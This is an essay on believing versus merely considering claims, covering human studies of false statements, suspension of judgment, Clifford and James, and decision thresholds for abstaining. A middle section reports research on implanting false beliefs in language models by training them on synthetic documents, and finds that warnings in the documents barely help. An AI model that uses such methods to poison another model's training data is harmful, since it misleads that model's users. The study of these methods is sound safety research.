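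Each student in the experiment saw only two interrupted false statements, and the rise from 21% to 33% narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.067). But two further studies in the same article were consistent with this result. Interruption had a similar effect even when people learned that a proposition was false before they took it in, and merely understanding a false proposition made them more likely to call it true later.

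In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Malone then tested whether false statements would affect decisions. In one experiment, as described by Marsh and Yang (2017), participants acted as judges and read reports of robberies, with true statements in black and false ones in red. The false statements made the crime worse in one report, for instance by giving the robber a gun, and milder in another. Half of the participants also had to watch for the number 5 among digits that crawled across the screen. These participants recommended an average of 11.15 years in prison when the false statements made the crime worse and 5.83 when they made it milder. The others recommended 7.03 and 6.03 years.

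### What interruption can and cannot show

The students in the Hopi experiment answered at the end of the session, so their answers show what they remembered, not what they believed as they read. A student who remembers the sentence about twyrins but has forgotten the word "false" may well call it true, even if she never believed it.

People may also have forgotten the word "false" because they learned so little from it. Someone who learns that a twyrin is not a doctor still knows almost nothing about twyrins. Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov (2005) therefore varied how much people learned from finding out that a statement was false. For example, learning that someone does not own a television is informative, but learning that someone does not walk barefoot to work is not. Interruption weakened people's memory that a statement was false, but only when they had learned little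 from its being false.

In a second experiment, the same researchers timed how quickly people recognised words that a statement implied. People were faster when they had been told the statement was true than when they had been told it was false or did not know whether it was true. If people believed by default, they should have been as fast with statements of unknown truth as with true ones. Spinoza could reply that people who know they have not learned whether a statement is true already perceive that their idea is inadequate.

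Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder (2013) directly tested whether the mind tags only false claims. Their participants read trivia from three sources, one always right, one always wrong and one right half the time. Participants who knew in advance how reliable each source was remembered truth and falsity equally well, even when tested a week later. If the mind tagged only falsehoods, memory for truth and falsity should have differed.

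Other critics have examined the role of readers' prior knowledge. Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann note that most of Gilbert's evidence came from invented facts, some about an imaginary animal called a glark. When they used claims about familiar subjects, people could reject the false ones even while busy with another task. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the Hopi experiment with statements about the real world. When the statements were plausible, people mistook false ones for true more often than true ones for false. The reverse was true for implausible statements. *Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way in the Battle With Disinformation*, a review of such research, concludes that people have spontaneous ways of rejecting what they hear.

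The prison sentences are better evidence than the Hopi answers, because the participants used the false statements to make a decision. But a busy reader may have missed the colour of the type, and would then have had good reason to trust a line in a crime report. Such a reader believed the statement because it appeared in the report, which does not show that understanding a statement is enough to make someone believe it.

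Taken together, the experiments suggest that distracted people who know nothing about a subject tend to retain a plausible claim but not the warning that came with it. This counts against Gilbert's view that people accept every claim before they can reject it. It fits better with Spinoza's own view, since he never said that an adult who knows about horses must first believe in the winged horse.

### Language models trained on text marked false

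The closest machine test of Spinoza's view is to train a language model on false claims while telling it that they are false. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not*, as part of a larger study of how to implant beliefs. They generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if a false claim were true. For each claim, they trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents along with ordinary web pages. The 24 claims ranged from the believable, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022, to the absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

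Training models on false claims usually worked, except with some of the absurd claims. The models relied on the false claims in tasks that never mentioned them, and mostly stood by the claims when another model argued against them. One model, trained on the claim that cakes bake best at 450°F, noted in its reasoning that 350°F is the common advice but still settled on 450°F.

The researchers then put a warning at the top of every document. In the short version, they explained that someone had inserted the document into the training data to make models believe something false. In a longer version, they also pointed out which parts were false. The warnings weakened belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on the others. Yet when the researchers showed a model these documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, it easily spotted the warning and recognised that the documents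 were false.

The model was a little like Spinoza's child, in that it absorbed plausible claims when it knew nothing that clearly ruled them out. But it also had the warning, which should have been enough to keep an attentive adult from believing them. The warning probably failed because training adjusts the model to make each word of a document more probable, including the words of the false claim, and a warning at the top does not change those words. A model can therefore absorb a claim in training without doing anything that resembles a person's considering it, which limits what we can infer from the result about Spinoza's view of minds.

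In another version of the experiment, the model did keep the claims apart from what it treated as true. Slocum and colleagues trained it on conversations that opened with an instruction listing the claims, calling them false, and telling the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer acted as if it believed the claims. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. When they used documents instead of conversations, the instruction to pretend still prevented belief in the absurd claims but only partly prevented belief in the others.

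Models may also learn to rely on labels that have proved useful. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a model on statements with two tags, one for reliable statements and one for unreliable ones. When they trained it on new statements, the model treated those with the reliable tag as true more than those with the unreliable tag. The warnings in the other study had no such track record. Making a source look respectable does not seem to matter much, since Slocum and colleagues found little change when they attributed the false claims to well-known people and institutions.

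### Reading a claim and training on it

A model is better able to withhold belief from a false claim when it reads the claim in its prompt than when it has trained on it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, compared the two cases in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They translated the model's intermediate calculations into words and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" came up. With a false claim in the prompt, these words came up much more than with an empty prompt. After the model had trained on documents that asserted the claim, they did not. Before that training, the model thus seems to have considered the claim without accepting it, as Descartes thought people could.

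Training can remove this ability. Sutradhar and Roger also trained a model on documents about thousands of false claims, putting each claim in a marked slot in the prompt before its document. The model learned to treat whatever was in the slot as its own knowledge, including claims it had never trained on. On simple questions, the original model relied on such a claim without citing the prompt in 9% of its answers. This rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. The signs of disbelief in the model's calculations also largely disappeared.

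Models without such training don't reliably separate considering a claim from believing it either. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models a trustworthy source and an untrustworthy one, and asked for a summary that ignored the second. In one comparison, the untrustworthy source still influenced 43% of the summaries by Llama 3.3 70B and 24% of those by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though the models had both the text and the instruction in their context. Newer models may do better.

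Training a model on a false claim may not make the model believe it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with no warning attached. In direct comparisons of the two capitals, the models preferred the false one at least 95.8% of the time. The models then played a game in which they answered yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick a capital. The false capital won only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did after training on true statements. A person who believed Berlin was the capital of France would give answers that led to Berlin far more often.

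The models in the cake study used their false claims much more widely. The training documents may explain the difference. Slocum and colleagues found that models trained on varied documents were much better at applying a claim in indirect tasks than models trained on paraphrases, and the statements about capitals came from templates. A model can evidently learn to repeat a claim without learning to use it. Conversely, some models still preferred the true capital when asked directly but made more wrong picks in the game.

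### What a designer can assume

People can often consider a claim without believing it, at least when they are paying attention and know something about the subject. A designer cannot assume the same of a language model, and should be especially careful about what goes into its training. Labelling a false document as false may do almost nothing to keep a model from repeating its claims, and correcting the text itself seems to work better. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on Facebook posts that exaggerated the number of arson arrests during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, and the models repeated the exaggerated claim in 15 of 36 later answers about the fires. After training on corrected versions of the posts, they repeated it in 3 of 36.

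It is safer to give a model unchecked claims in its prompt, where it can at least recognise them as doubtful, but the designer still has to build a safeguard that stops the model from using them. The designer also has to test that safeguard on decisions that depend on the claims, because a model that gives the right answer when asked directly may still act on the wrong one.

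## When suspending judgment is justified

People can usually consider a claim without believing it, so they can usually follow advice to suspend judgment. When they should follow it depends partly on what suspending judgment is. If it is only a lack of belief, poor evidence is enough to justify it. If it also involves a plan to find out the answer, whether the answer is worth having should matter too.

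### Considering a claim and not believing it

On the traditional account, a person suspends judgment on a claim if she has considered it and neither believes nor disbelieves it. Guilielmo, in *Suspended Judgement Rebooted*, defends a version of it because everyday cases seem to require nothing more. For example, a pedestrian who sees a car coming and can't tell whether it will stop has suspended judgment, but she doesn't seem to have committed herself to anything.

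A person can consider a claim and have no belief about it without having a neutral opinion about it. For example, she may start to think about the question, get bored and turn to something else. In *Suspending is Believing*, Raleigh adds the case of someone who avoids forming any opinion because she fears that thinking about the question will give her a panic attack.

Guilielmo therefore adds that the lack of belief must result directly from examining the claim and must reflect the person's inability to judge it in the circumstances. This rules out boredom but makes another case harder to explain. Wagner's *Committing to Indecision* (2024) describes a juror, Jane, who has heard the first of four witnesses and is inclined to think the defendant guilty. She holds back because she knows that an early opinion would make her a less fair listener. Jane seems able to judge, yet she suspends judgment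 by choosing not to.

### Suspending judgment in order to find out

In *Why Suspend Judging?*, Friedman (2017) asks why anyone with poor evidence would take up a neutral attitude when she could simply stop believing. Friedman answers that people suspend judgment in order to inquire, and argues that a person suspends judgment on a question exactly when she is inquiring into it. Inquiring in this sense means having the question on one's agenda, wanting an answer and being alert to relevant information, even if one isn't actively gathering evidence.

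The first half of this claim is that everyone who inquires has suspended judgment. Friedman notes how odd it is to say "I know who won the election, but I'm curious about who won". A person can know something and still wonder about it. Someone might know that a colleague is on leave in Paris, forget it for a day, and wonder why the colleague missed a talk. But something has gone wrong in such a case, and Friedman concludes that people ought not to inquire into questions whose answers they already know. Friedman's proposed explanation is that inquiring always involves suspending judgment, which conflicts with knowing the answer.

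The second half is that everyone who suspends judgment is inquiring. The best argument for this concerns defective questions. Someone who learns that Thomas Jefferson never owned a Ferrari should stop wondering what colour it was, and should also stop suspending judgment about its colour. If suspending judgment is a way of inquiring, we should expect both to become inappropriate at the same moment.

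Raleigh objects that a person can inquire without suspending judgment, for example by gathering more evidence for a claim they know is true in order to persuade others. Raleigh also objects that people can suspend judgment without inquiring, as they do on questions they have no hope of answering, such as whether the universe sprang into existence ten minutes ago, complete with false memories. Friedman answers the second objection by saying that a person can keep a question open without doing anything about it. For example, a detective who has exhausted every lead on how a thief left a building can reasonably stay curious.

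Raleigh answers that if mere openness to new information counts as inquiring, then people are inquiring into almost everything they know, since a reasonable person stays open to evidence that she is wrong. They would all then be breaking Friedman's own rule. This is a strong objection to the second half of the claim. It seems that a person can give up on a question and still be neutral about it.

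### Judging that one cannot tell

Raleigh thinks that suspending judgment about a claim involves believing that one cannot yet tell from one's evidence whether it is true. The person must also neither believe nor disbelieve the claim, and her belief about her evidence must be her reason for staying neutral. Raleigh's main argument is that evidence can make it reasonable or unreasonable to suspend judgment. Evidence can do the same for beliefs, but not for hoping or imagining. If suspending judgment includes a belief about one's evidence, that explains why the evidence matters. On this view, nobody could suspend judgment about everything, as Arcesilaus recommended, because each suspension would involve a belief.

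The pedestrian is a problem for this account because she can be unsure about the car without thinking about her evidence. Small children and dogs raise the same problem. Raleigh accepts that a toddler can be hesitant or uncertain, but holds that suspending judgment takes more sophistication.

Two of Wagner's examples suggest that the belief may not be enough either. Uriah, an amateur astronomer, has read several theories about what came before the Big Bang, finds none convincing, and keeps looking. Agnes, a physicist, has worked on the question for decades and concluded that science will never answer it. Both could truthfully say that they can't tell, but only Agnes has a settled neutral opinion.

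Wagner (2022), in *Agnosticism as settled indecision*, explains the difference this way: Agnes is undecided and is also committed to her indecision. Agnes treats it as the result of her inquiry and stops inquiring. The later paper extends this idea to Jane, who commits to staying undecided until she has heard all four witnesses.

This view explains how someone can change her mind while remaining neutral. Suppose Agnes hears that a new theory has convinced an old friend who used to be as sceptical as she is. She might decide that the question is not hopeless and start looking for an answer again, although she has no more idea what it is than before. But the view fits the pedestrian badly, because she commits herself to nothing. Wagner could say that the pedestrian is merely undecided, but Guilielmo would call this an ordinary case of suspended judgment.

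### Believing a claim without relying on it

Flamini (2024), in *An Account of Suspended Judgment as Suspended Acceptance*, describes a kind of suspension that is compatible with belief. The account relies on the philosopher Jonathan Cohen's idea that accepting a claim means deciding to use it as a premise in a particular context, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer, for example, can accept that her client is innocent while having no opinion about it. Suspending acceptance means deciding to use neither the claim nor its negation as a premise.

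Flamini's example is a detective who hates a politician and believes, partly because of press reports, that he is a murderer. She knows that her politics shouldn't guide the investigation, so she assumes neither his guilt nor his innocence, looks at all the evidence, and discovers that his wife committed the murder. The account explains well how people with opinions can be impartial. It is also realistic about how much control they have, because people can choose their premises more easily than their beliefs.

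Yet if someone asked the detective halfway through the investigation what she thought, she would say the politician did it. Raleigh holds that a person who believes a claim has failed to suspend judgment on it, even if she sincerely says she is keeping an open mind. The detective's belief may also influence her without her noticing, for instance by making some witnesses seem more honest than others. Despite these objections, this account may be the most useful one for an answering system, because a designer can check which claims a program relies on without first deciding what the program believes.

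These accounts conflict less if people use "suspending judgment" for several different things. McGrath, in *Being Neutral*, distinguishes agnosticism (a neutral opinion), suspending judgment (putting off a judgment), and the aim of finding out. Different reasons bear on each. In one of McGrath's cases, a patient has had suspicious spots on her skin several times, and the tests have always been negative. She has good reason to think that the latest spots are harmless too, but a test will settle the matter in a few days. The coming test gives her a good reason to put off judgment, but it isn't evidence about the spots, so it can't justify a neutral opinion about them.

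### What the evidence supports

Evidentialists think that only evidence can justify an opinion, including a neutral one. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster, 2024) quotes Richard Feldman and Earl Conee's rule that suspending judgment is justified when a person's evidence on balance supports neither a claim nor its negation.

Suspending judgment can be justified even when the evidence favours a claim. The evidence may be too weak for outright assent, as with the urn in which 51% of the marbles are blue, though how strong it must be is a further question. The person may also be unable to assess the evidence reliably. McGrath describes someone comparing two insurance plans at midnight, tired or after two drinks, who has until the following evening to decide. The documents may clearly favour one plan, but she has good reason not to trust her reading of them yet.

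When a question has more than two possible answers, a person can reject some and suspend judgment on the others. In an example of Wagner's, someone who wonders which planet is the smallest knows that it isn't Jupiter or Saturn but is undecided among the other six. She needs evidence to rule out Jupiter and Saturn, just as she would need evidence to choose Mercury.

A person can also lose their evidence for a belief. Wagner imagines Cole, who sees an object that looks red and then learns that the room is lit only by red light. He should stop believing that the object is red, but he has no reason to think that it isn't, so he is in the same position as before he saw it.

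Schuster reports Alexandra Zinke's distinction between two ways to justify suspending judgment. The usual justification is privative, meaning that the person lacks sufficient reason either to believe a claim or to reject it. She may have almost no evidence, or her evidence may point both ways, as when a dog in a photograph has a husky's white coat but not its blue eyes. Schuster finds a parallel in image classifiers that can decline to answer. A positive justification is itself a reason to suspend judgment, for example that a cup is a borderline case between blue and green, or that the result of a fair lottery depends on chance.

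The difference affects what a person should do next. A clearer photograph might settle the dog's breed, but someone who has already seen the cup in good light will learn nothing more by looking longer.

The lottery is more puzzling. If there are a million tickets, a ticket-holder has better evidence that hers will lose than for most of what she believes. If she compares only the support for each side, she should believe it will lose. But many people feel she should keep an open mind until the draw, and Raleigh thinks she can reasonably do so. If that is right, strong odds are not always enough for assent, and suspending judgment is not the same as being about 50% confident.

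Raleigh also reports an argument by Friedman for this second conclusion. Applied to coins, the argument is that a person can suspend judgment about each of ten tosses, and it seems that she can therefore also suspend judgment about whether all ten will land heads, although the chance of that is only 1 in 1,024.

### Clifford and James

In "The Ethics of Belief" (1877), the English mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The ship was old and had often needed repairs, and he had begun to doubt that she was seaworthy. But an overhaul would be expensive. He told himself that she had survived many storms and that Providence would protect the families on board, and he came to believe sincerely that she was safe. She sank in mid-ocean, and he collected the insurance.

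Clifford says the shipowner was guilty of those deaths because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had. He would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. Clifford concludes that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe something on insufficient evidence.

The story alone does not support such a general rule, because few beliefs put a shipload of people at risk. Clifford includes trivial beliefs because he thinks each unsupported belief makes a person more credulous, and that credulity spreads. He offers little evidence for this psychological claim. Another objection is that the shipowner's real offence was failing to have the ship inspected, which he could have done even while believing it was safe. Clifford accepts that the action was wrong too, but replies that someone with a strong belief can't investigate it fairly. Jane has the same worry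 about listening to the other three witnesses.

William James, the American philosopher and psychologist, answered Clifford in "The Will to Believe" (1896). He pointed out that gaining truth and avoiding error are separate aims. A person who believed nothing would avoid every error but would also miss every truth. James thought Clifford cared far too much about error, and compared him to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound. The evidence can't settle how much weight each aim deserves, because it shows only how likely a mistake is, not how much it matters.

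James did not conclude that people may believe whatever they like. He allowed them to believe ahead of the evidence only under these conditions:

1. The choice is live, meaning that both options are real possibilities for the person.
2. It is forced, so that there is no way to avoid choosing. Whether to go out with or without an umbrella is not a forced choice, because one can stay at home.
3. It is momentous, like an invitation to join an expedition to the North Pole, which may never come again.
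4. The evidence cannot settle it.

These conditions don't excuse the shipowner, because an inspection could have settled his question. James agreed with Clifford about most of science, where researchers can usually wait before deciding. His main concern was religion. He argued that if it is true, people who suspend judgment lose its benefits just as surely as people who reject it.

Guilielmo makes a related point about Pascal's wager, the argument that everyone has to bet for or against God. Since there is no neutral bet, the agnostic in effect bets against God, as the atheist does. But this shows only that the two may act alike. Similarly, the pedestrian has to cross or wait, but waiting doesn't give her an opinion about the car.

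James has a better argument from beliefs that help make themselves true. Someone who won't believe a new acquaintance likes her until she has proof may be so cold that he never does. An evidentialist can explain part of this. If she knows that trusting people tends to win them over, she has some evidence that it will work this time. She could also behave warmly without believing he likes her, as the lawyer accepts her client's innocence. Clifford himself allowed people to act on probabilities when their evidence didn't justify belief. James might reply that the acquaintance would notice she didn't believe it.

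James seems right that people need some way of weighing truth against error, and that the evidence doesn't supply it. His case for believing ahead of the evidence is weaker, because most of his examples require only action.

### Suspending judgment despite ample evidence

If gaining truth matters as well as avoiding error, suspending judgment can also be a mistake. McGrath gives the example of a politician who suspends judgment on climate change because believing in it would pressure him to act against his donors' wishes. He may not be aware of this motive. Suppose he has read the scientific reports and has no serious objection to them. His evidence is ample, so by Feldman and Conee's rule he isn't justified in being neutral. On Raleigh's account, his belief that he can't tell is badly supported. McGrath holds that people without an excuse can be blameworthy for suspending judgment from bad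 motives like this one.

Ranalli argues in *Suspensive Wronging* that we can wrong people by remaining undecided about certain questions that concern them. For instance, if security footage clearly shows that someone else stole the petty cash, a manager who says he is "keeping an open mind" about the accused employee treats her unfairly, even though he hasn't accused her himself.

A duty to believe whenever the evidence is sufficient would be too demanding. A person in a waiting room could count the floor tiles, but does nothing wrong by not thinking about them. The duty is more plausible if it covers only questions a person has taken up. Some duty of this kind seems necessary, because otherwise a person could satisfy Clifford's rule by believing nothing.

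The duty also limits how long someone may wait. Jane may be justified in staying undecided after one witness because she knows she may be biased. But Wagner says she should give up her plan to wait if very strong evidence turns up before the last witness has spoken.

### Norms for people and systems

These norms apply to a person's assent and to a system's commitment. "Agreed" means that Clifford and James could both accept the norm and that it fits all the accounts of suspension above.

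1. If a question can wait and the evidence is not sufficient for any answer, do not assent to one. Agreed.
2. Do not suspend judgment on a question you have taken up if the evidence is sufficient and you are in a fit state to assess it. Agreed, although people dispute how much evidence is sufficient and whether the prospect of better evidence justifies a delay.
3. Do not suspend judgment just to avoid an unwelcome conclusion. Agreed.
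4. If a question rests on a false assumption, reject the question. Agreed.
5. If you learn that your grounds for a claim were bad, withdraw your assent, but do not assume that the claim is false. Agreed.
6. Do not assent on insufficient evidence even when the choice is forced and momentous. Disputed: Clifford accepts this and James rejects it.
7. Suspend judgment when the answer depends on chance, even if the odds strongly favour one side. Disputed, because the evidence that a lottery ticket will lose is so strong.
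8. Keep inquiring for as long as you suspend judgment. Disputed: Friedman holds that suspending judgment always involves an inquiring attitude, while Raleigh and Wagner think that a person can reasonably stop.

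## How much confidence a commitment needs

Neither Clifford nor James said how much evidence is sufficient for assent. Decision theory gives the exact confidence a system needs before it commits to an answer, if someone can say how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a system scores 1 for a correct answer, 0 for withholding and −L for an error. L is the harm of an error relative to the benefit of a correct answer, so if L = 3, one error cancels out three correct answers.

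If p is the probability that the candidate is correct, committing to it gains 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p. The expected score is therefore p − L(1 − p). Since withholding scores 0, the system should commit only if p − L(1 − p) > 0. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, so the system should commit only if

p > L/(1 + L).

For a candidate with an 80% chance of being correct, three different penalties give these results:

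| Penalty L | Threshold L/(1 + L) | Expected score if p = 0.8 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | Commit |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | Commit |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.0 | Withhold |

If the penalty for an error, L, is 0, the confidence threshold is also 0, and the system should guess however unsure it is. As L grows, the threshold approaches 1 but never reaches it, so Descartes' demand for certainty would follow only if the penalty were infinite.

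A scorer can produce the same behaviour by giving partial credit for withholding. Kalai and colleagues explain that if withholding earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer and errors earn nothing, a system should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, which is also the threshold for L = 3.

The formula assumes that withholding does no harm. If withholding carries a penalty of W points, the threshold falls to (L − W)/(1 + L). With L = 9 and W = 1, it falls from 0.9 to 0.8, and the 80% candidate becomes borderline.

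### Chow's rule

In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow published a rule for machines that sort inputs into categories, such as printed characters into letters. In the version given by Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, a correct answer has a penalty of 0, an error has a penalty of 1 and abstaining has a penalty of α, which is less than 1. If the most probable category has probability p, the expected penalty for choosing it is 1 − p. The machine should therefore abstain when 1 − p is at least α, which means when p is at most 1 − α.

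This is the same rule in different units. With a penalty of L, abstaining scores 1 point less than a correct answer, and an error scores 1 + L points less. Dividing both losses by 1 + L makes the loss from an error 1 and the loss from abstaining 1/(1 + L). If α is this abstention loss, then 1 − α = L/(1 + L). Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 correspond to abstention losses of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that a system can follow the rule without knowing the exact probability. If the penalty for abstaining is 0.2, the system only needs to know whether p is above 0.8, not whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

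*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which each input has its own penalty for abstaining, and therefore its own threshold. Penalties can also differ between types of error. Suppose a system classifies tumours, and L is 99 for calling a malignant tumour benign but 3 for calling a benign one malignant. The system should output "benign" only if its confidence is above 99%, and "malignant" only if its confidence is above 75%. It should refer all other cases to a doctor.

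In practice, designers know neither the probabilities nor the penalties exactly, as *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out. The paper proposes limiting how often the system may abstain, so that designers don't have to specify the penalties. Other researchers choose a target accuracy and then have the system answer as many questions as it can while meeting it. A system can meet such a target and still give answers it should withhold. If it gives 90 answers with a 99% chance of being right and 10 with a 60% chance, its expected accuracy is about 95%, but with a penalty of 3, it should have withheld the 10 weaker answers.

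### James's two aims as a ratio

Later philosophers derived a threshold for belief from James's two aims, gaining truth and avoiding error. In *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, Dorst gives a true belief the value T, a false belief the negative value F, and suspended judgment the value 0. A person who wants her beliefs to be as accurate as possible should then believe any claim in which her confidence exceeds −F/(T − F). With T = 1 and F = −L, the threshold is L/(1 + L), as before. Dorst credits Kenny Easwaran with proving the result first.

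The confidence threshold depends only on the ratio of the reward for a true belief to the penalty for a false one. *How inaccurate is your total doxastic state?* (2014) uses a reward of 0.4 and a penalty of 0.6, which gives a threshold of 0.6. A reward of 1 and a penalty of 1.5 would give the same threshold. In these terms, James thought Clifford had set the penalty far too high.

Dorst argues that L must be greater than 1. Someone who cared more about gaining truth than avoiding error could improve her score by believing both that a fair coin will land heads and that it will land tails, since exactly one of those beliefs would be true. That would be absurd, so the threshold for belief should normally be above one half. The threshold can be lower on an exam where a candidate has to pick a single answer, because she cannot collect points by picking them all.

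Suspending judgment and never having thought about a question both score 0, so the scoring does not distinguish between them. Someone can use it to decide whether a belief is worth having, but not what attitude to take if it isn't.

### Partial commitment

A system can give a partial answer. Levi (2005), in *Degrees of Belief*, describes an inquirer who wants both to avoid error and to get informative answers, and who can therefore rule out some options while staying undecided about the rest. How much the inquirer will risk for the sake of information depends on a number q between 0 and 1, which Levi calls boldness. If there are n options and ruling out any of them would be equally informative, the inquirer should reject each option whose probability is below q/n, because rejecting an option adds q/n to the value of the answer but adds the option's probability to the risk of error.

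Suppose a system has to identify a dog's breed from a photograph. It gives Labrador a probability of 0.55, retriever 0.25, husky 0.15 and dachshund 0.05. With q = 0.8 and four options, the cut-off is 0.2. The system rejects husky and dachshund and answers "Labrador or retriever", which has an 80% chance of being right.

We can check that this is the best answer by scoring each possible answer as its probability minus 0.2 for every breed it leaves open. "Labrador" scores 0.55 − 0.2 = 0.35, "Labrador or retriever" scores 0.80 − 0.4 = 0.40, and "Labrador, retriever or husky" scores 0.95 − 0.6 = 0.35. A less bold system with q = 0.5 would have a cut-off of 0.125 and would rule out only the dachshund. A system that had to either name one breed or abstain would have abstained at a threshold of 0.75.

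Olsson (2006), in *Potential Answers*, objects that a reply like "red or white" does not really answer the question of what colour a liquid will turn. The person asking wants a colour, and the reply gives only the strongest conclusion that the evidence allows. How much this matters depends on what the person needs. A kennel that charges by size can use "Labrador or retriever", because both are large dogs, but someone filling in a breed certificate cannot.

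The result also depends on how the options are divided. If a user asks "Is it a retriever?" and the two possible answers are equally informative, the cut-off is 0.4. The system should then say no, even though it left retriever open when asked for the breed. A designer can prevent this inconsistency by keeping the original list of four breeds. Ruling out "retriever" then counts as ruling out one option in four, so its cut-off stays at 0.2.

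### Who should set the penalty

Kalai and colleagues observe that users rarely say how confident a system should be before it answers. They note that OpenAI's published specification for its models ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking requires only that L be greater than 0, so it fits almost any confidence threshold.

The user often knows best how serious an error would be, and the wording of their question may hint at it. Dorst describes a lottery in which Steve has 480 of the 1,000 tickets and 520 other people have one each. People asked "Who do you think will win?" would naturally say Steve, although he will probably lose. If they were asked "Do you think Steve will win or lose?", they would naturally say that he will lose. Dorst argues that the first wording lowers the penalty for naming the wrong person. If the penalty falls from 2 to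 about 0.92, the threshold falls from two thirds to 0.48. A chatbot could similarly treat "just give me your best guess" as a request for a low threshold, and a question about the safe dose of a child's medicine as a request for a high one.

If there are no clues about a user's stakes, the developer has to choose a default. Suppose that nine users in ten lose as much from an error as they gain from a correct answer, while the tenth loses 99 times as much. If a correct answer is worth the same to everyone, the average penalty is 10.8 times that value, which gives a threshold of about 0.92. The system would then withhold an answer it is 80% confident in, even though nine of the ten users would be better off with it. The choice is easier for the developer of a tool for one kind of work. Levinstein argues in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* that the right way for someone to score their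 own confidence depends on the decisions they expect to face. Those decisions are easier to predict for a hospital's tool than for a general chatbot.

A system can also state its confidence along with its answer, so that users can apply their own thresholds. Wheeler (2014), in *Character Matching and the Locke Pocket of Belief*, reports the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's complaint that turning high confidence into plain belief throws away good information. A system that is 80% sure but answers only "yes" loses information in this way. But Kalai and colleagues warn that some users ignore low-confidence warnings, and for them it may be better to withhold the answer.

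The user should not always have the final say on how much confidence an answer needs, because an error may harm other people. Clifford's shipowner could save the price of an overhaul by sending his ship out without one, but the emigrants aboard could drown. If he had asked a system whether the ship was seaworthy and said a rough guess would do, the system should still have used a penalty for a wrong answer that reflected the danger to the passengers.

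### Whether stakes change warrant

Two passengers have read the same timetable, and both are 95% confident that the last train leaves at 6:10. One is going home, and the other is carrying a kidney for a transplant. Clearly, the courier should ring the station to check. It is less clear whether she lacks warrant for believing the timetable, or has warrant but should check anyway.

One argument that she lacks warrant is that assent usually closes a question. If she may properly accept that the train leaves at 6:10, it seems odd to tell her to find out when it leaves. Warrant also requires that the evidence be good enough, and the evidence alone does not determine how good that is.

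Low stakes, however, do not seem to create warrant. A contestant in a quiz with no penalty for wrong answers should guess even if he has only a 25% chance of being right, but he should not believe his guess. Albert, who answered "1603" while thinking he was guessing, was wise to answer whether or not he had warrant for believing his answer. Flamini's distinction between believing a claim and using it as a premise suggests that the courier, similarly, can believe the timetable and still decline to rely on it when so much depends on the train.

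This seems the better view, because the two passengers have the same evidence about the train. It also lets a designer keep the confidence separate from the penalty. If a system lowered its confidence from 80% to 60% merely because a question was about an elevator, its confidence would no longer match its accuracy. A designer who also applied a high threshold would be counting the danger twice.

### Lotteries

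The threshold rule can allow a system to contradict itself, even when the stakes are clear. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999999 probability of losing, which is above the threshold for any penalty smaller than 999,999. The rule therefore allows the system to say of each ticket that it will lose, but together these claims contradict the fact that one will win. Raising the threshold does not solve the problem, because it recurs in a larger lottery.

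*Levi and the Lottery* (Olsson 2006) compares several answers to the lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg first set out. Kyburg accepted that a rational person can believe of each ticket that it will lose, as long as she does not combine these beliefs into the single belief that they will all lose. Olsson objects that her beliefs still contradict one another when taken together, so she knows that at least one of them is false. Luc Bovens and James Hawthorne avoid this objection by using "belief" to mean only high confidence, which leaves room for doubt. Olsson replies that calling this confidence "belief" then serves no purpose, since nobody goes on to treat the belief as settled.

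Levi answers that what someone should accept depends on the question. If the question is which ticket will win, each of the n tickets has a probability of 1/n, which is never below the rejection threshold of q/n, so the inquirer rejects none of them and suspends judgment. If the question is only whether ticket 1 will win, the inquirer may conclude that it will lose. But she is not permitted to answer this question separately for every ticket and then accept all the answers together.

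She may, however, take the tickets one at a time and update her probabilities as she goes. Olsson works through this with a threshold of 0.99. Once she has excluded all but 99 tickets, each remaining ticket has a 98/99 probability of losing, which is just under 0.99, so she stops. She has avoided contradicting herself, but there is a 99.99% chance that the winner was among the 999,901 tickets she excluded. It would be safer for a system to tell one ticket-holder that her ticket will lose without using that answer as a premise when the next one asks.

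It is still unclear whether a single ticket-holder should believe that she will lose. Suppose that after the draw a newspaper reports that ticket 4,217 has won, and the paper misprints one result in 10,000. The report is less likely to be true than her earlier prediction that she would lose, yet most people would accept the report and keep an open mind about the prediction. One explanation is that the report depends on the result. If another ticket had won, the paper would almost certainly have printed another number. Her prediction was based on the odds before the draw, which would have been the same even if her ticket was going to win.

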